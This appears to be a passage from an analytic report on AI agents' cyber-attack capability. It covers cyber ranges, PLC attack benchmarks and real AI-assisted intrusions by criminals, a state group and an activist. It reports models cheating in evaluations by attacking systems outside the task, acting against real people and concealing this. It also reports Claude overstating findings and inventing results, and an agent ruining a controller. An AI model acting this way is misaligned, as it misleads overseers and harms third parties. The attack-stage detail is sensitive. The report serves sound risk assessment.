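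The security expert Bruce Schneier found the May figures suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check the details against it. Anthropic said patching was slow partly because its reports were recent and partly because maintainers were overloaded, and that some had asked it to slow down.

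Results from companies that fix their own software are easier to trust, because the companies' developers have to decide whether each flaw is worth fixing. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI considers the jump in exploiting flaws clear but is unsure how large the practical advance in finding them was. Two later models show a similar gap in Anthropic's own tests, where Opus 5 came close to the more expensive Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.2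 is better at finding flaws (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

If that gap persists, a group with only a mid-range model could find many possible flaws but lack the skill to exploit them. Defenders with the same model would gain more, since they mainly need to know where the flaws are.

### A weakness in configuration

A flaw in a product's code affects every customer who runs that version, and one patch can fix it for all of them. An organisation can also make itself vulnerable by setting up a sound product badly, for example by giving a user account more access than it needs. No manufacturer will issue a patch for that, so the organisation has to find the mistake itself.

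AISI tested whether models could find such mistakes in its own research platform, which runs on rented cloud servers. Over two weeks, staff used several models to attack a separate copy of the platform that had the same defences but no real data, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.

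One model found a way to reach other users' work and data by combining five steps, none of which needed any action by those users. AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought a routine review would probably have missed the weakness. They have since fixed it. Model use cost under £150 for this finding and less than £1,000 for the whole project.

The price excludes the time AISI's specialists spent building the test and checking the results. Asking a model to review the source code took the least preparation but the most staff time overall, because experienced engineers had to sort through many exaggerated or wrong reports. Results were more conclusive when an agent could try things on the running system or when a security researcher directed the model. An attacker could skip some of the sorting, since one working path is enough.

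An outside attacker would first have needed a researcher's account, and might have been noticed. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. The exercise is therefore better evidence that a model can cheaply find weaknesses a security team has overlooked than that it could have stolen from AISI undetected.

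### Old flaws, open code and industrial software

Benchmarks of known flaws may overstate how well a model would do with an unfamiliar one, because its training data may include descriptions of the known flaws, or even exploits for them. But this matters less for organisations that are slow to install patches. Once a manufacturer publishes a fix, an attacker can study it much as the models in ExploitBench did. A plant that leaves a flaw unpatched for years faces about the same risk whether a model works out the exploit or reproduces it from training data.

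Most of these tests also use open-source software, which researchers can legally copy, rebuild and share. An attacker who targets a commercial product often has only the finished program, which is much harder to read than source code. Models are getting better at understanding such programs too. On a test of this skill, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%, according to noze. However, exploiting a program takes more than understanding it.

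How well these results apply to a utility depends on which of its computers the attacker targets. Huff and colleagues found that most of the known exposure of plants is in ordinary products, and tests on browsers and operating systems are reasonably good evidence about those. They are weaker evidence about programmable logic controllers and the specialised programs that engineers use to run them, because a model has probably seen less public material about such products. But a 15-year-old controller may have none of the defences that make V8 difficult to exploit, so a model that struggles with a modern browser might still succeed against it.

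## Tests on simulated company networks

An exploit for a browser or a database usually gives an attacker one machine. Taking over the rest of a company's network can take hours or days more. A model that does well on separate exercises may still fail at this, which requires keeping track of what it has learned and recovering when a plan goes wrong. Researchers therefore also test models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack does no damage. AISI has tested several generations of models this way. In April 2026 the best of them finished its first company range in three attempts out of ten. By November another model was completing a much harder range every time.

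### How a range works

The researchers connect virtual computers into a network like a small company's. They give the agent a goal, a command line and a starting point, then let it work alone until it reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its allowance. They reset the network before each new attempt.

The simplest score is the share of attempts that reach the goal. Early models never reached it, so AISI also counts the steps completed in each attempt. Its first simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a planned attack route of 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

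Counting completed steps shows progress long before any model finishes an attack, but some steps take much more work than others. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, so any comparison with human speed is rough.

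### From two steps to the whole network

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, averaged 1.7 steps when allowed to read and write up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8 steps with the same limit.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. With a budget of 100 million tokens, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. By May AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

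With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, so it was probably better. A group that tracks only the names of new models could miss an improvement like this.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulated network, The Last Ones, had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

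### What a larger token budget buys

An agent on a long task uses most of its tokens on attempts that fail. It reads error messages, tries other approaches and rechecks machines it had given up on. If it is limited to 10 million tokens, it may have to stop halfway through a promising idea, whereas 100 million would let it follow that idea and several others. The operator only has to allow a longer run and pay for it.

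*Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found that each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If the pattern continued, the next six steps would take a budget of a billion tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Operators needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

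This affects two of the barriers that have limited non-state groups, expertise and money. A group that got stuck used to need someone who knew more, but now it can sometimes spend more on AI instead. The cost of each further step rises steeply, although a better model may reach the same point for less. Criminals with ransom income can afford this more easily than the terrorist supporters in Europol's court cases, who dealt in small sums.

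The benefit may be smaller on a network that defenders monitor. On The Last Ones, a failed attempt only uses up tokens, but at a real company it can also trigger an alert. An agent that makes ten times as many attempts gives defenders more chances to notice it.

### Measuring the pace of progress

Ranges take a long time to build, and in May AISI had only two. To estimate how fast models are improving, it uses a larger set of shorter exercises and a measure called the time horizon. AISI estimated how long each exercise would take a human expert by timing experts on more than a third of the exercises and using experts' estimates for the rest. The time horizon is the exercise length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, calculated from its success rate on exercises of different lengths. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning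 work that would take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model takes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to just over two hours at the first rate and to roughly nine hours at the second. AISI does not treat either estimate as a forecast.

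Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than both trends implied. The size of the gap is unclear because the exercises had become too easy for them. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, researchers need exercises that it often fails. AISI's longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too when AISI removed the limit on tokens. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

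The earlier trend looks fairly solid. Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and figures from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply 4.2 months. However, the exercises are self-contained and cover only some of the skills a real attack requires, so a model with a nine-hour horizon could not necessarily carry out every nine-hour attack.

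### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test and expected the next one to last. It spent five months designing, building and securing the new test, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

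The builders of The Last Ones deliberately left a route for the attacker. In Zero Energy, they left none and followed many standard defensive practices, so an agent could succeed only by finding something they and the reviewers had missed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

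GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in some headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compared that time with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this comparison does not show how long human attackers would need to pass the test.

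Even twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always beat this range. A model with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 7% chance of the same result. How the model would do on other networks is more uncertain, because all the runs attacked the same one and may have depended on the same few oversights. Twelve runs on twelve different networks would be much better evidence of how often the model could break into a well-built company network.

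AISI reports that both Astra models formed ideas about possible weaknesses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before. This behaviour may matter more than the score, because defenders can prepare for known techniques, but a model that does its own research may find undocumented weaknesses specific to one organisation.

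The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI believes the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. A model can reach that level in one of two ways, one of which is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

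Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on commercial software and hardware and saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This is compatible with the Zero Energy finding if "hardened" means different things in the two tests. Zero Energy was well built, but nobody was monitoring it, and the models did not have to break in from outside.

### Starting inside the network

A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting into the network. AISI plans to test the next version starting from both outside and inside the network.

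The error weakens the result but doesn't make it worthless. The Last Ones also starts inside the network, and real attackers often get that far with a stolen password or a deceptive email, which may take little skill. But because both ranges start there, neither shows whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the first stage separately in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, where six models attacked 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities. Companies often expose such applications to the internet, so attackers commonly get in through them. GPT-5.5 did best, but in an average attempt it exploited only 16.1% of the vulnerabilities. It usually missed those several pages deep in an application.

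That percentage understates the model's usefulness to an attacker, who does not need to exploit every vulnerability. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 exploited at least one vulnerability in 12 of the 15 applications. Not all of these exploits would have given it a foothold in the company's network, but a group that can choose among many companies could move on from the ones where the model fails.

### Safeguards and cheating

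AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has tighter safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

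Safeguards have many chances to stop an agent that works for 15 hours, so a refusal rate below 100% could still prevent most complete attacks. But a company can test only the tricks it knows about, and a persistent user can try again. These safeguards also do little against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

Models can also get a high score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the test software for the answer. GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In another AISI exercise,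 agents took action against real people and organisations.

Asking the models did not help much, because they often failed to mention what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read the records of each published capability test by hand. They know of no case in which a model was credited for cheating in those results, but they can't rule out having missed some, and cheating will get harder to notice as models improve. Other testers have had worse trouble. CAISI discovered that models had found answers to hacking exercises online, and cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

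Cheating is less likely to explain the results on Zero Energy than on most tests. The models had no internet access, and there was no official solution to find because the builders had planted no route. Some kinds of cheating are also evidence of danger. Looking up an answer doesn't show that a model can attack a new target, but breaking into a neighbouring system because the intended one is too difficult would be useful to a real attacker, even though it breaks the rules of the test.

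### Whether defenders would notice

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team. A security team can make a large difference, as an exercise by CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, shows. CISA's human testers got into three computers at one organisation, but the security team cut off all three within 20 minutes and the testers had to abandon their original route, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. When the exercise resumed on the assumption that the testers already had access, they found other routes through badly configured accounts and cloud services.

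GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 40 times as long as those 20 minutes. A team that reacted as quickly would have had many chances to interrupt the run, but only if the agent did something the team could see.

For the second half of AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which only 43 were on a route to the goal. Some of the networks had anti-virus software or honeypots, which are fake systems meant to reveal intruders. In some, a simulated defender reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

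The agents started with a foothold in a simulated company network and had to take over as many machines as they could. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of these tasks on average, and no other model averaged more than about 15%. With detailed hints about the network's weaknesses, GPT-5.5 reached 46.3%.

The model did worse here than on The Last Ones, which it had finished, but the conditions were harder and each attempt had to end within two hours. The agents also made mistakes that an experienced attacker would avoid. They spent much of their time on machines with no useful weakness, and in one case they took over an internal website but did not search it properly for the passwords they needed next.

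The agents were better at recovering from automatic defences than at staying hidden. When anti-virus software deleted one of their programs, they could change it and quickly get back in. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues think these signs could alert real defenders to an attack. In AISI's cloud exercise, the more advanced of the two alarm systems also detected agent activity, but the other detected nothing.

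Those models date from the first half of 2026. Later ones may be quieter, though the little evidence available suggests that GPT-6 Astra is not. On Irregular's test of long, many-stage attacks, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were almost equal on evasion exercises, at 52% and 51%. The evasion scores are imprecise because Irregular's set of short exercises has only 22 challenges across three areas, but a large improvement would probably have shown up. The Zero Energy runs don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is quieter, because they had no defending team.

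In November the NCSC reported that attackers' agents in real incidents were using familiar weaknesses and tools that gave them no new capability, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Existing monitoring should therefore have some chance of recognising these agents. But the agency also found that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, which leaves defenders less time to act on an alarm.

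All of this helps only organisations that have someone to respond. A large electricity company may have a security team on duty day and night, but a town waterworks may have one person who looks after the computers alongside other duties. An agent that starts there on a Friday evening could finish before anyone reads the logs, so a simulated network without active defenders is a fairly realistic test for such a utility. The agent would still control only the office network, but an attack on office computers led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its pipeline.

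## Tests on industrial control systems

An agent that controls a utility's office network still has to reach the operational technology, work out how to communicate with the controllers, and change something that affects the industrial process. Researchers have tested these steps much less than break-ins to office networks. Success rates in the published tests range from about 5% to 100%, largely because the tasks differ widely.

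### Reaching the plant

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* reports that the best models of February 2026 completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview could not finish the range either.

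AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show that industrial systems were too difficult for the models, because Mythos Preview had got stuck on the range's IT sections. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps that come before the control system. If a model never reaches the controllers, its low score is not evidence of how well or badly it could attack them.

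According to AISI, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May. It could therefore sometimes handle both the IT and the industrial part. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI does not seem to have published a Cooling Tower result for any later model. It tested the two Astra models on Zero Energy, which simulates only an office network.

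*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes newer tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised system at the edge of the network to an industrial control network. If a security team needed 20 minutes to respond, as in CISA's exercise, the agent might already be inside the control network.

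A perfect score shows that the models could complete the scenarios, but not how much harder a plant would have to be to attack before they failed. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises security assessments for industrial companies, along with laboratories that replicate real equipment.

An older experiment shows how much preparation by experts can add. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that in summer 2025 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. The aim was to let defenders rehearse an attack, improve their protection and run the attack again. PNNL (2026) reports that reconstructing one attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, and estimates, without a timed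 comparison, that it would normally have taken weeks.

PNNL's researchers had written some of the agent's tools in advance. When one of those tools failed, Claude switched to another known technique without help, so it was doing more than following a script. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that a model can save specialists time than that it can replace them.

### Making a controller do harm

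An attacker who gains access to the control network may still fail to cause any physical effect. The controller may ignore a changed value, overwrite it a moment later, or correct for it as it would for any other disturbance. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this last stage separately in *PLCBench*. They connected four commercial programmable logic controllers, each from a different manufacturer, to simulated processes: a single tank, a heating process, an evaporator in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four connected tanks. The controllers ran their control programs throughout, and the simulation responded to their commands as real pumps and heaters would.

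The agent began with network access to a controller. Zhou and colleagues gave it the controller's address, a description of the process, a harmful state to bring about, and readings from the process as it ran. The agent had to find out how to communicate with the device and which of the stored values mattered. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour. A run succeeded only if the harmful state lasted 30 consecutive seconds, according to a record of the process that the agent could not see or alter.

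Five models made 48 attempts each, and 75 of the 240 attempts (31.3%) succeeded. GPT-5.5 succeeded 38 times, while the other models succeeded between 5 and 15 times each. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process, but in all three attempts with only 9 of the 16 combinations. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7, whose developers usually release open-weight models, succeeded 5 and 9 times respectively.

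Most of the failures happened at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never obtained valid data from the controller. Almost all of these runs involved two controllers, each of which yielded valid data in only 12 of 60 runs. The agent obtained valid data in nearly every run on the other two. Each controller communicates in its own way, but the devices also differ in other respects, so Zhou and colleagues could not tell which difference was responsible.

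In another 62 runs, the agent changed a value that the process depended on but could not keep the process in the harmful state long enough. The control programs counteracted its changes, and some of the simulated processes had automatic protection, such as forced cooling above a certain temperature. The four connected tanks were the hardest to attack because the agent had to keep two levels within particular ranges at once. Only 11 of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value there succeeded.

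A lack of process knowledge is one of the barriers that have limited non-state groups. In these tests, controlling the small simulated processes was hardly an obstacle for GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value. But the agents had received a description of the process, and each simulation had only a few tanks or heaters. An outside group would first have to obtain such a description for a much larger plant. In a separate comparison, among runs in which an agent made a relevant change, the share that reached the harmful state rose from 44.2% to 64.0% when agents had more detailed live readings. Keeping process data away from intruders may therefore give a plant some protection.

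### Exploiting a flaw in a controller

The agents in PLCBench used the controllers' ordinary functions for reading and changing values. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in a controller's software, which may give much deeper control of the device. The software's source code is usually private, and the attacker cannot easily see why an attempt failed.

In September 2026 the security company Forescout described how its researchers had asked Claude to adapt a working exploit for one controller to a similar model with the same publicly known flaw. They already had the second model's software and a device of that model to test on.

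Claude produced a working exploit, but only with a lot of help. A researcher steered it away from dead ends, supplied technical details, pointed it to the relevant part of the software and switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use. Claude then produced two useful variants of the exploit in 12 minutes. When the researchers asked it to build something that would give them continuing control of the device, one of its attempts damaged the controller beyond repair.

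Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller intact. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI lets people without specialist skills attack controllers this way. Forescout also expects attackers to prefer easier methods for now, such as tampering with controllers exposed to the internet.

That judgement may not hold for newer models, which might need much less guidance, since Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. Forescout mainly worries that a model could eventually repeat this work across many kinds of controller at little extra cost. But the experiment covered one exploit on one device, and the researchers already had an exploit for a closely related device, so neither the cost nor the success is a good guide to what would happen with an unfamiliar product.

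### Plans on paper

The security company Frenos ran the largest study by number of tests, which involved no attacks. It gave ten AI models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach particular objectives, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan.

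Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the strongest American open-weight model in 5.2%. So none of the top three models was open-weight, and a group that relied on models it could download would have done much worse.

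Oddly, three frontier models scored below an open-weight one. They may have refused some requests, or the set-up may have suited some models better than others. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check these explanations or repeat the tests. Harry Thomas, a Frenos co-founder, said the set-up was relatively simple and that a better one could have improved the results.

A plan that looks correct on paper can still fail at a plant because the planner's information is out of date, a password doesn't work, or a device responds unexpectedly. Plans with more steps also have more chances to fail. If each of ten steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would work only about 35% of the time. An agent can recover from some failures by trying something else, but a written plan does not show whether it would. The 62 PLCBench runs that changed a relevant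 value without lasting effect show how the right general idea can fail in practice.

Planning still matters, because working out a route through an unfamiliar plant used to require an experienced person. But Frenos sells security products and benefits if utilities are alarmed, so it would be better to know the models' names and the scoring rules before relying on the 90% figure.

Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's agent completed 32 of 34 challenges in an industrial security contest and finished sixth. The three best human teams each completed 33. The agent handled a wide range of industrial security problems, but competition results need caution because the organisers designed each challenge to have a solution, and problems in a real plant may not have one.

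### What the scores measure

| Test | Equipment | What the model received | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Simulated network and control system | Access to the network | Completing all seven steps |
| PLCBench (Zhou and colleagues) | Real controllers, simulated processes | Access to a controller, a process description and live readings | A harmful state lasting 30 seconds |
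| Frenos study (Sabin) | None | Information about potential targets | A complete attack plan |
| Controller exploit (Forescout) | One real controller, no process | An existing exploit, the device's software and an expert's help | Running chosen code on the controller |

Forescout used the most realistic target but gave Claude the most help. Cooling Tower is the only one of these four tests in which an agent had to get through IT systems and then attack industrial systems, though everything in it is simulated. PLCBench gives the best evidence about physical effects, because agents got no credit for changing a value unless the process responded. Success rates such as GPT-5.5's 79% in PLCBench apply to an attacker who has already reached the controller and knows what it does. A group starting outside a utility would have a lower chance of success, but none of these tests measures how much lower.

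### What the tests leave out

Many plants have a separate safety system that shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous, whatever the main controller does. PLCBench's automatic protections are a partial substitute for such a system, and they did make the agents' task harder. But the published results do not show an agent defeating an independent safety system, which may use different equipment or a mechanical device, such as a relief valve, that software cannot change. An attacker who wanted to cause an explosion or a toxic release would usually have to get past such a system, but one who only wanted to interrupt a service might not, because a safety shutdown also stops the supply.

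Staff can also shorten an interruption by taking over manually, as they did at Muleshoe and in Ukraine, so the amount of harm depends on how quickly they can do so. PLCBench ends its measurement once the harmful state has lasted 30 seconds, before anyone at a real plant would have had time to reach a valve. Its results can therefore show that the agent can overcome the controller, but not that customers would lose their water or electricity.

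Operators may also notice an attack before any damage occurs. They might see a tank filling at an unusual hour, hear a pump start, or get a call from a customer. To keep the attack going, an intruder might have to falsify the operators' readings as well as change the process. PLCBench did not require the agents to hide anything, and it did not include people who could disconnect the controller. A test with experienced operators on duty would show whether an agent could keep the process in a harmful state while they tried to stop it.

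Most of these tests also score only whether the agent achieved its goal. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford University student project by Ho, also recorded side effects. Four models had 30 minutes each to look for weaknesses in a simulated water treatment plant, under rules like those for a professional security test. Claude Haiku found 8 of the 10 planted weaknesses, but during its test the plant passed only 17% of the regular checks that it was working and its chemical levels were safe. The other three models found one or two weaknesses each, and the plant passed every check during their tests.

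With one run per model, this is only weak evidence that more active agents cause more disruption. But Forescout's ruined controller is consistent with it, and Sabin notes that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack might disrupt them. Such accidents could be enough for a group that would be satisfied with any stoppage rather than a precise physical effect, so tests that count only planned effects may understate the risk from clumsy attackers.

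## AI-assisted break-ins at real companies

Real companies' defences vary much more than those of test networks. Since 2025, AI agents have broken into dozens of real organisations. Criminals, spies and at least one activist directed some of these break-ins, and others happened by accident while AI companies were testing their models.

### A criminal with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Within about a month, the campaign had potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic did not say how many of the 17 lost data or whether any paid.

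The criminal lied to Claude about the purpose of the work and gave it standing instructions for how to do it. Claude looked for exposed systems, collected passwords inside the networks and chose which files to take. It also used stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. But Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later, adds that these intrusions began with remote-access systems that were already compromised, and that people were still closely directing the work.

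Anthropic concluded that one person with an agent could now do as much damage as a criminal team. This person attacked seventeen organisations in a month, which makes that plausible, but nobody knows what they could have done without Claude. Anthropic reported little about the model's mistakes beyond some failed early attempts to hide malware from security software. The ransom notes and instructions it published are simulated, so outsiders cannot use them to judge the quality of the model's work.

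### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

The attackers had built software that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

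Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so it measures activity rather than expertise. Judging a proposed attack in ten minutes may require an experienced hacker, and someone also had to design the software that coordinated the agents. A group without such people could not expect to achieve 80–90% of the same result.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* nevertheless called the attack "fully automated".

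### Objections to the first reports

Some security researchers doubted the espionage report. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, saw nothing new in the attackers' methods. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could use to look for the same intruders. Anthropic also corrected its initial figure for the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to several per second.

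There was less disagreement about methods than it seemed. Anthropic itself reported that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, and that what was new was how an agent combined them. As for the missing technical traces, Anthropic said it had shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, which helps them but does not let anyone else verify its account. Its 2026 reports do include technical traces for several cases.

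Some outsiders were sceptical, but Axios reports that Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, thought attackers were probably abusing other companies' models in the same way.

There is now much less reason to share Tentler's doubt about what the models could do, because later models have taken over much harder test networks with no human help. The complaint about verification still applies to the 2025 campaign, because no victim has published an account that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

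### Criminals and an activist in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most damaging criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider. They also reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline, and claimed that, through an energy company, they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes.

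Several of these break-ins spread from a supplier to its customers. After entering one software provider, an affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, too fast for a company that checks its security alerts once a day to stop them.

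A Russian-speaking criminal group stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

The case closest to the concern about independent groups involves a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic counted. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also used Claude to help exploit a previously undocumented flaw in common website software and build a search service where anyone could look up, by name, people linked to a political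 movement.

Fourteen out of 42 is a high success rate for one person, and higher than the Chinese state group seems to have managed a few months earlier, though the targets were probably easier. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious attackers. But it does not describe what the activist could do beforehand, so we can't tell from this case whether a beginner would have succeeded. The attacks harmed people's privacy, and Anthropic does not report that they stopped any service.

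Google has described two other criminal cases. In the first, a group used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool and planned to use it on many victims. The group's mistakes probably interfered with that plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and the vendor has since fixed the flaw. In the second, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a team of agents there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. That case is good evidence that agents speed up the later stages of a theft, but it does not show that they can carry out the initial break-in.

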